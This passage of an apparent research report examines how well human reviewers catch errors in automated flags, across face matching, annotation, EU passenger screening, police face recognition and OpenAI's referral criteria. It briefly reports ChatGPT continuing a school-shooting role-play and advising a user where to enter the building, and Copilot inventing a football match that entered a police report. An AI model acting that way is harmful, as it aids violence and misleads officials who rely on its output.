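Comparing an unfamiliar face with a photograph is hard even without a machine. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In a further test, they did no better than students.

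The following year, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) added software to the task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. The software compared a passport applicant's photograph with more than a million others and showed the eight that looked most similar. The participant had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among them and, if so, to pick the right face. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant.

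| Participants | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists on an ordinary working day, yet they were no better than untrained people. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and years of service did not predict their scores. The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. They were as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was absent when he was there. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from natural ability.

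Face recognition has improved greatly since 2015, so the software in this experiment is out of date. Better software finds the right person more often, but it doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's task easier. White and colleagues point out that searching a very large database turns up strangers who look very much like the applicant, which makes the list harder to judge.

In later experiments, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces shown with a machine's label that was right, wrong or marked the pair as unresolved. Without a verdict, they recognised only 40% to 69% of mismatched pairs. They generally did even worse when the label was wrong.

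### Annotators who see a model's suggestion

Checking a flagged post against a written rule resembles annotation, in which people label material to train or test a model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

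How many errors people caught depended mostly on the kind of error. They corrected 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions on the screen. The same difficulty made people reject good suggestions. Only 21% accepted a correct figure when they needed to understand an accounting distinction to see that it was right. A terrorism reviewer's hardest cases are of this kind, because the reviewer can read the words easily but has to decide whether they amount to glorification.

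Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and their accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for the other half). Requiring extra work for one button therefore seems to affect how willing people are to reject a suggestion more than how well they judge it. This supports Larkspur's plan to ask for a short reason on both buttons.

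A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who distrusted AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

Suggestions seem to be even more influential when a decision has no agreed answer, as with many decisions about extremist content. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people labelling each excerpt. For conversations about health in New York, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when nobody saw the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when people did see them.

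These people had not become careless, since they took no less time than the others and failed simple comprehension checks no more often. They also felt more confident in their answers. They followed the suggestions even when told that they came from AI. One rare label, for people who based their vaccination decisions on data, became nearly five times as common. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might make better suggestions, but people would have even less reason to question suggestions that sounded more plausible.

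### Why two people who see the same score are not independent

Schroeder and colleagues also found that suggestions made people agree with each other more often. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without seeing them, but 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. An operator who saw only the final labels might take this agreement as a sign of quality, without knowing that all five people had seen the same suggestions.

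The effect on Larkspur's two-person rule can be large. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of false flags and both must agree before a video comes down. If their mistakes are unrelated, each reviewer approves 25 of the day's 250 false flags, but both approve the same flag in only two or three cases.

Suppose instead that 200 of the false flags are obvious and everyone rejects them, while the other 50 have a high machine score that leads each reviewer to approve them half the time. Each reviewer still rejects 225 of the 250, so the catch rate is still 90%. But both will approve about a quarter of the 50 high-scoring flags, so 12 or 13 innocent videos come down each day, five times as many as before. If the score led both reviewers to approve the same 25 flags, the second reviewer would prevent no wrongful removals.

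Showing reviewers a machine's suggestions also distorts measurements of the machine. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored an average of 0.47 when the annotators had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. Larkspur's estimate of precision would be distorted in the same way if it used decisions from reviewers who could see the machine's score. It needs a separate group of reviewers to judge a mixture of flagged and ordinary posts without knowing which is which.

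### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Results like these led Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, to argue that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others rely on officials to decide when to depart from the machine's advice, but Green cites evidence that people tend to override it in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

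Seven of the documents require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the person can overrule the system, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Green replies that many officials already have the power to overrule, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check.

He concludes that a requirement people cannot fulfil is worse than useless, because it reassures the public about a system that nobody should have adopted and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Larkspur's managers, for instance, could tell a regulator that a person checks every flag. When a news report was removed, they could blame the moderator, who had 15 seconds to read it.

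Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, which now expects overseers to be aware of automation bias, but his evidence indicates that awareness is not enough. His argument about blame is also hard to dispute, since managers decide how many reviewers to hire and what those reviewers see.

But his claim that people cannot do the job is too sweeping. Beck's annotators caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another, and facial examiners clearly outperformed ordinary passport officers. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Even poor oversight can reduce harm. The trusting team in the worked example catches only half of the false flags, but that still spares 125 wrongly flagged videos a day.

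Green also argues that if people must often overrule an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That makes sense for a tool that recommends jail or release. It fits a search tool less well, because a classifier that finds 94 extremist videos among five million is useful even though reviewers should reject most of its flags. But Green's argument does apply to a search tool if the operator lets its flags take effect by default and relies on reviewers to stop the wrong ones.

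His proposed remedy is more convincing than his pessimism. He wants an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts the system. A company cannot easily hold a public vote on its moderation tools, but it can measure and publish the share of machine errors its reviewers catch.

### Changes that may help reviewers

Training is the common remedy with the weakest evidence. The West Point result is encouraging but shows only that one well-educated group did better than another. Passport officers did not measurably benefit from years of practice, perhaps because they seldom learned whether their decisions were right. White and colleagues cite other research in which feedback on each decision improved face matching. They also recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task, which is sensible because one officer scored 20% and another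 85%.

There is better evidence for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. The face-matching experiments suggest why, since people did worse with a wrong label than with no label. This supports Larkspur's plan to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, but the plan will not be enough if reviewers can then revise their answers freely. The medical specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first. When advice moved those estimates across a cut-off like those used to decide treatment, it corrected 29 mistakes and caused 38. Larkspur could require reviewers who change a verdict after seeing the score to point to something in the post that justifies the change.

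Explanations help when they make the machine's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting the system's proposed path reduced over-reliance on the system in hard mazes, where checking the answer without the highlighting took a lot of work, but made no difference in easier ones. This partly answers Green, whose evidence on explanations is older.

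For a video match, the equivalent of the highlighted path is the original frame shown next to the uploaded one, because a reviewer can see at once whether they are the same. A language model's paragraph on why a post "glorifies violence" is much harder to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that such fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

Another option is selective deferral, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Letting a model clear obvious false flags, as Larkspur might, is a simple version. The method depends on the machine's confidence being low when it is wrong. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested a system in which three language models judged Korean posts for hate speech and sent the posts they disagreed about to people. All three models agreed on 143 posts and were wrong about 31 of them, or 22%.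 These unanimous mistakes were more common on posts that Korean annotators had found difficult, which are the posts that most need human review. That is a good reason for Larkspur to keep checking a sample of the flags its model clears.

### How far the results apply to counter-extremism work

Each experiment resembles one part of the work and differs from it in ways that affect the result.

| Experiment | Closest counter-extremism task | Important difference |
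|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues: cadets identifying aircraft | Checking an item against a short guide within seconds | About half of the advice was wrong, and mistakes had no consequences |
| White and colleagues: passport officers checking lists of faces | Deciding whether a traveller is on a watchlist | Half of the lists contained the right person |
| Beck and colleagues: checking emissions figures | Applying a written definition to a flagged post | Every figure had a correct answer |
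| Schroeder and colleagues: labelling conversations | Interpreting an ambiguous slogan | The annotators were not specialists, and no label was officially correct |

Some of these differences probably make people look worse at catching errors than professionals would be. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did something close to their real job. The passport officers are an important exception, because they did badly at a task modelled on their own work.

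The experiments were also easier than real work in other ways. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and Beck's annotators spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. FRA's interviewees described moderators who have less than half of those 48 seconds for each item and must meet targets all day. Genuine matches are also far rarer in real work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. They also cite laboratory research in which people missed more false identity documents when only 10% were false. Finally, the emissions tables contained no text written to deceive a moderator.

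Most of these experiments also leave out the fear of blame that makes removal seem the safer choice, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is held accountable.

Larkspur therefore can't use the catch rate from any of these experiments as its own. For planning, it could assume anything from 30% to 90%, which in the worked example means from 175 down to 25 innocent videos removed every day. That range is too wide to justify letting the system's flags lead to any removals until Larkspur has tested its own reviewers on cases with known answers.

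## Human checks on alerts about people: borders, face recognition and police intelligence

Experiments leave a wide range of possible catch rates, which records of real alerts could narrow. But agencies seldom publish how many alerts their reviewers rejected, and almost never publish what happened to the people whose alerts the reviewers accepted. EU air passenger screening is one of the few cases with published rejection figures.

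### Passenger records in the EU

Under an EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit one or two days before departure. Software compares the records with police databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria for suspicious travel. Examples of these criteria from the European Commission (2020) include a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. Staff must review every match by hand, and passengers never learn of the matches that staff reject.

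In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the police or other authorities, so they dropped 81% of those flagged. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25% and staff passed on 0.04%, dropping 84%.

The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on this document in June 2022, when it ruled on the directive in *Ligue des droits humains*. The court wrote that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be incorrect matches. Five out of six is 83%, and the Commission's percentages support that for 2018 but are slightly lower for 2019. The judges also treated every dropped match as a mistake. Some countries tell their staff not to forward matches for offences outside the directive, so a dropped match may have correctly identified someone wanted for one of those offences.

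These figures do show that reviewers reject a great deal, which is more than anyone could say of a team that approves everything. They don't show how many errors got through. Suppose that 60 of the 590 flagged passengers were worth examining and 530 were not. Two very different teams could then produce the published result:

| | Careful team | Poor team |
|---|---|---|
| Matches passed on | 110 | 110 |
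| Correct matches among them | 55 | 20 |
| False matches among them | 55 | 90 |
| Correct matches wrongly dropped | 5 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 83% |
| Wrongful clearance rate | 8% | 67% |

The number 60 is invented, but no published figure rules out either column. Someone would have to follow up the 110 and re-examine a sample of the 480 to tell the teams apart.

The Court upheld the directive, on a narrow reading of it, and its reasoning leans heavily on the human check. Automated screening had already identified some dangerous passengers, so the false matches did not make it useless. However, the judges held that its suitability "essentially depends on" the proper functioning of the review that follows. They set requirements for that review:

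- Countries must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that different members of staff treat similar cases alike.
- The reviewer checks whether the match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening discriminated.
- Staff may not forward a match unless the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion.
- The unit keeps records of the automated screening and of the human review.
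- Where the two results differ, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's.
- The person affected must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though not necessarily to see them in advance. The court must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence.

The judgment also restricts the software, partly to protect individual review. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, a unit may not use a self-learning system that changes its own criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that individual review may become pointless if nobody can find out why a program produced a match. The same concern applies to a fixed model that is too complicated to explain. The criteria must also account for facts in a passenger's favour, and staff must revise the criteria from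 experience to reduce false matches. A unit can do this only if it learns what happened after it forwarded a match.

These are good requirements, and most of them would suit Larkspur's review of posts. None of them sets a minimum catch rate, though.

### What Germany publishes

Germany gives more detail than most countries because opposition members of parliament keep asking for it. The government's answers appear in the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

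| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers screened | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from police databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from suspicious travel patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases staff passed on | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Of these, alerts about objects | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Officers found the passenger and confirmed a wanted person | 10,426 | 12,819 |

Staff checked every case and dropped nearly 60% of them in both years. In 2022, staff passed on only 20% of matches (87,845 of 441,608), according to a preface by the Bundestag members who asked the questions. Part of the apparent improvement may come from how matches were counted, because the later answers group several matches for one passenger into a single case.

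The reviewers appear to have far more time per case than content moderators do. The German unit had 100 staff and 247,042 cases in 2025, or about 11 cases per person per working day. Even if only a quarter of the staff reviewed matches, each would have had roughly ten minutes per case.

About three-quarters of the forwarded cases in 2025 concerned objects that the police were looking for, and the government has not evaluated what officers did about those. Officers met the passenger and confirmed a wanted person in 12,819 (53%) of the other 24,200 or so cases. The resulting measures included 1,556 under arrest warrants, 5,408 open checks and 2,549 cases of police observation or covert checks.

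The other 47% are not necessarily errors. Some passengers book a flight and never board it, officers may miss others in the arrivals hall, and a match with a travel pattern need not involve a wanted person. The government did not say how many people officers stopped and then found to be somebody else. An officer at the gate learns this within minutes, so a unit could count these cases by adding one box to a form. The figures also combine terrorism with other serious crime, so they cannot show how well the system finds terrorists.

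It is also unclear how often Germany revises its travel patterns. In October 2025 it had 83 in use. The oldest had been running since December 2021, six months before the judgment, but a pattern's age doesn't show whether anyone has reviewed it.

The number of matches also depends on how many flights a country screens. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press summary, explains that countries may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat. Germany chooses which of these flights to screen by assessing risk, and by the end of 2025 its selection covered every route into the country from elsewhere in the EU.

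### Face recognition on the street and in investigations

A passenger unit has a day or more to check a match. With live face recognition, an officer has to compare two photographs and decide whether to stop the person as they walk past the camera. Passport officers found the same comparison hard in the laboratory.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, academics then at the University of Essex, watched six of the Metropolitan Police's London trials in 2018 and 2019. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) is now out of date as a measure of the software, but it remains unusually informative about the people using it. They could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped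 showed that the software had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Officers therefore caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. The true figure may be lower, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers let pass, and some of them may have been on the watchlist. The sample is small, but it comes from real police work, and the catch rate falls in the middle of the range from the experiments. Fussey and Murray also noticed that officers tended to presume they should stop the person. The force preferred to divide its errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. Both calculations are correct, but an officer cannot use the force's rate to judge how far to trust a particular alert.

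The software has improved much since then. In its annual report of September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted about 2,000 alerts in a year, from more than three million faces. It classed ten alerts as false and said that none of them led to an arrest. Its deployments produced 962 arrests overall. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is a reason for concern, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups. The force produced these figures itself, whereas independent observers counted the errors in the earlier trials.

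If only one alert in 200 is false, an officer may work for months without seeing one, and the experiments suggest that people check less carefully when errors are rare. In February 2024, for example, officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, for nearly half an hour after a false alert, although he showed them several identity documents. Someone who can prove his identity should be able to end such a stop in a minute or two.

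The more serious documented errors of 2025 and 2026 come from retrospective searches, in which police compare an image from a crime scene with stored photographs. In January 2026, the Guardian reported, police arrested a software engineer at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, where he said he had never been. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said the arrest was based on officers' own visual assessment after the software had flagged him as a possible match, which means that officers had checked the match and accepted it.

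A New York case from 2025 went wrong in a similar way. According to the New York Times, software matched grainy footage with several men, and the victim picked one of them out of a set of photographs police showed her. He spent more than two days in jail, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had first described. Her identification wasn't independent of the software's match, because the software had searched for faces resembling the suspect's and was likely to find an innocent man who looked like him. Evidence that doesn't depend on facial resemblance, such as height, a phone's location or a work record, is a much better check.

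Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face recognition software that police use to search their national database. At one match threshold, it returned false matches for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered a stricter threshold, then reversed the order when forces complained of losing leads. Under the stricter threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Investigators wanted more possible matches and relied on officers to remove the extra false ones, many of which would concern Black and Asian people.

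### An invented football match in a police assessment

An officer who receives a face recognition alert can tell that it is one, whereas text from a chatbot can lose any sign of its origin as soon as someone pastes it into a document.

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had told the local safety advisory group for public events that it preferred to admit no away fans, and on 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give them no tickets. Such bans are rare. According to a UK Parliament report, Rangers fans could return to Manchester in 2010 even though disorder around a match there two years earlier had injured 39 police officers.

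After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, set out his preliminary findings in January 2026. As Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, explains, one interviewee from the force told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the report, most of them about a Maccabi match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. They include these:

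| Police statement about Amsterdam | Evidence Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentions one alleged assault on one driver, and attacks on other vehicles |
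| They tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports record three incidents with flags |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot. At least one of the other errors may have come from an officer's memory. He had spoken to Dutch commanders online in English, nobody recorded the meeting, and he threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

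In February 2026 Parliament's Home Affairs Committee attributed more to the software. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban on Israeli* (Harris, 2026) reports that the committee had seen confidential evidence about some of the key claims. LBC reports that some of the claims the force repeated to officials and MPs originated in a Copilot query. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* reports that a committee member told the Commons these included information about the fans' conduct. Because the evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell which lines of the table came from the software.

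The dates don't support the claim that an AI error caused the ban. The invented match appeared in writing eight days after the group had given its advice, and neither of the force's two earlier oral briefings mentioned it. The police also based their recommendation on the likelihood of large protests. Cooke believes that commanders already had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they made the recommendation, but they could have had the West Ham match in mind only if someone had run the search by then. The invented match did matter on 24 October, when the group was supposed to rely on the report for its fresh look.

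Several people could have caught the error. The commander who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force, but not all of his material had passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the event did not help prepare it. The advisory group received the report from people it had reason to trust. Staff also based their main media messages on the report. As late as 21 November, an assistant chief constable repeated to the committee the claim that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Cooke found that fans had targeted individual Muslims, not residential areas.

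Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief. According to The Jerusalem Post, the committee found that the force readily accepted evidence that reinforced its assumptions about the fans. The invented match fitted what officers already believed, so it gave them no reason to check. In most of the experiments, by contrast, the machine's wrong answer conflicted with the person's own judgement. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

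The force also had trouble finding out where the statement had come from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and MPs that it had not used AI. Steerpike, a column in the Spectator, quotes his earlier explanation that one person had made one Google search, and his later letter apologising and naming Copilot. He said he had honestly believed the first account. He has since left his post. The force had not authorised AI for such work at the time, so a rule against using it would have made little difference without a check on what went into the report.

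A better safeguard is to put the source beside every factual claim, with the name of the person who opened it. A reader who saw "Copilot" next to the West Ham match could have checked a fixture list in under a minute. Likewise, each sentence in a language model's summary of a seized phone should cite the message it is based on. Someone outside the team that wants a particular decision should then check a few claims, starting with those that most support that decision.

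### A correction that did not reach the police

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers did find the software's error. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's software, which scans school camera footage for weapons, flagged the packet as a possible gun.

Omnilert says its reviewers examined the image and forwarded the alert to the school district's security staff within seconds. The security staff saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station for support. The boy said about 20 minutes passed before several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him before they found the packet.

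The district's superintendent said that the program had done its job, which was to raise an alert for people to check. The software and the security staff did both do their jobs. If the district measured the staff's catch rate, this case would count as a success, because they correctly rejected a false positive. The process as a whole still failed, because the alert went to someone who could call the police and the cancellation did not reach her in a form she noticed.

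Reviewing an alert before anyone else sees it would prevent this but cause some delay. For a possible gun at a school, a district may reasonably decide to tell everyone at once. It then has to make the cancellation as prominent as the alert, send it to everyone who received the alert and have each of them confirm receipt. Whoever calls the police should first check the alert's current status, and a dispatcher should be able to pass a correction to officers already on their way. Twenty minutes would have been ample time for these steps.

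Larkspur's route for specific threats has the same weak point, because whoever is on duty may act on an alert that two colleagues are about to dismiss. They should all act on one shared record that shows the latest decision, not on forwarded messages. Larkspur could test this by raising a false alert, cancelling it after two minutes and checking who still believes it.

### Screening the social media of US visa holders

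In March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Unnamed officials said the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In October 2025 three American trade unions sued the government, alleging that it uses AI and other automated tools to monitor visa holders' opinions. Neither the anonymous accounts nor the unions' complaint proves how any such tool works, and no public figures show how many people it flagged or how many flags were wrong.

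There is stronger evidence of what officials did by hand. University teachers brought a case that went to trial in Boston in July 2025. There, a senior immigration official said a team of analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. In September the judge ruled that officials had violated the constitutional right to free speech by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian views.

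The list from the website worked much like a machine's flags, because strangers had chosen the names by criteria the government did not control, and the analysts saw only the people on the list. The analysts evidently filtered it heavily, since they wrote reports on no more than 4% of the names. As with the passenger records, that proportion doesn't show whether they picked the right people.

A human review can find too little evidence against someone and still not prevent action against them. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written a student newspaper article criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The Washington Post reported that an internal State Department memo, written days before her arrest in March 2025, found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. The department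 revoked her visa anyway, under a broader discretionary power, and immigration officers detained her for about six weeks. Whether or not software helped select her, the reviewers had no power to stop the case. For a human check to count, an agency has to require that a finding of no evidence ends the case unless a named official records in writing why it should continue.

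## Deciding when to report a person to the police or offer help

A referral, which passes information about a person to the police or a support programme, can prevent an attack, but it can also send police to the home of someone who was only writing a story. US officials acted against Rümeysa Öztürk even though a review had found no evidence against her. In a Canadian case, reviewers at OpenAI, which develops the ChatGPT chatbot, found a user's conversations alarming. The company did not tell the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

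### From a flagged conversation to a decision about the user

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Software flags an account or a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a fuller investigation, though few cases get that far. Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI does not list the criteria or give a time limit for any step.

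A reviewer deciding whether to close an account has to judge whether the user broke the company's rules, and most of the evidence is on the screen. But when the company is deciding whether to refer someone to the police or for help, it has to judge what that person may do next, which depends largely on things it cannot see, such as whether there is a gun in the house.

Many people who break the rules are therefore no threat. A user who makes a chatbot act out a massacre may not want to hurt anyone. The user who asked a chatbot about a synagogue over several evenings may have broken no rule, but could be far more dangerous. A company should be able to decide whether to refer someone separately from whether to close their account, and to offer help in either case.

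### The Tumbler Ridge case

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the Canadian case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but did not refer the user to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

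On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal. Police found her dead at the school. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

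The review found the violation, so the dispute is over the threshold for referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, also citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

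British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. The province alleges that reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Other plaintiffs claim that executives concerned with public and political relations influenced the decision. Dnews reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, says this is false.

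Marc Miller, the Canadian minister responsible for online safety legislation, said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. If the company's account is right, the fault lay mainly in the rule, and more careful reviewers would probably have reached the same result under it. If the province is right, the reviewers recognised the danger but had no power to act on it.

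Neither O'Leary's letter nor these press reports attribute an ideology to the attacker. The case is therefore evidence about handling threats of violence, and it would be a mistake to count the attacker as a missed extremist.

### What changed in OpenAI's criteria

In 2025 OpenAI announced that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Futurism reported. O'Leary describes a more flexible version of this criterion, developed with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts.

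| | Earlier criteria | Revised criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk required | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence of a plan | OpenAI looked for "credible and imminent planning" | The user need not mention a target, means or timing |
| Commitment | OpenAI "may refer" the case | OpenAI notifies the police |
| Account found in June 2025 | Closed without a referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

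OpenAI's basic test has barely changed, but the company now accepts less explicit evidence. The word "imminent" is still a problem because the attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so a reviewer who took the word literally could reject the same case again. OpenAI says it would now refer the account, so it must interpret "imminent" loosely, and its reviewers need to know how loosely. Meta's undefined exception for news reporting caused a similar problem.

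It is also easy to claim in hindsight that a new rule would have caught a killer. A fairer test would mix the killer's account with several hundred others and have reviewers apply the rule without knowing what any of the users did later. The company could then count how many other people the reviewers would report to the police.

In a letter 16 days after the killings, O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently started loosening its criteria before the attack. She did not mention re-examining accounts that the company had closed under the earlier criteria. Whenever Larkspur loosens its own threshold, it should reopen recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

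### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to more than 200 in a quarter

Mint, an Indian newspaper, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a meeting at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. At the time the company referred roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its lawyers argued for more user privacy.

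Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a Texan who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, although he had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised him where to enter the building. Employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't prove the decision was right, because most people who alarm a reviewer will never attack anyone, and the company had to decide without knowing whether he would.

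OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make about 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. Looser criteria probably explain part of the increase, and more users or better detection could also have contributed. The company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how many conversations it had screened.

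OpenAI claims the referrals are disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI notified the FBI, which notified Brazil's justice ministry. Police held him for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, before the quarter began, so he cannot be one of the 200. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida.

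OpenAI publishes exact figures for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company has promised a regular report on violence prevention from early 2027, but has not committed to specific metrics. To judge the threshold for referral, outsiders would need to know how many referrals the police considered serious, how many involved people the police already knew about, and how many led to a visit that found nothing.

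### Arguments for and against reporting earlier

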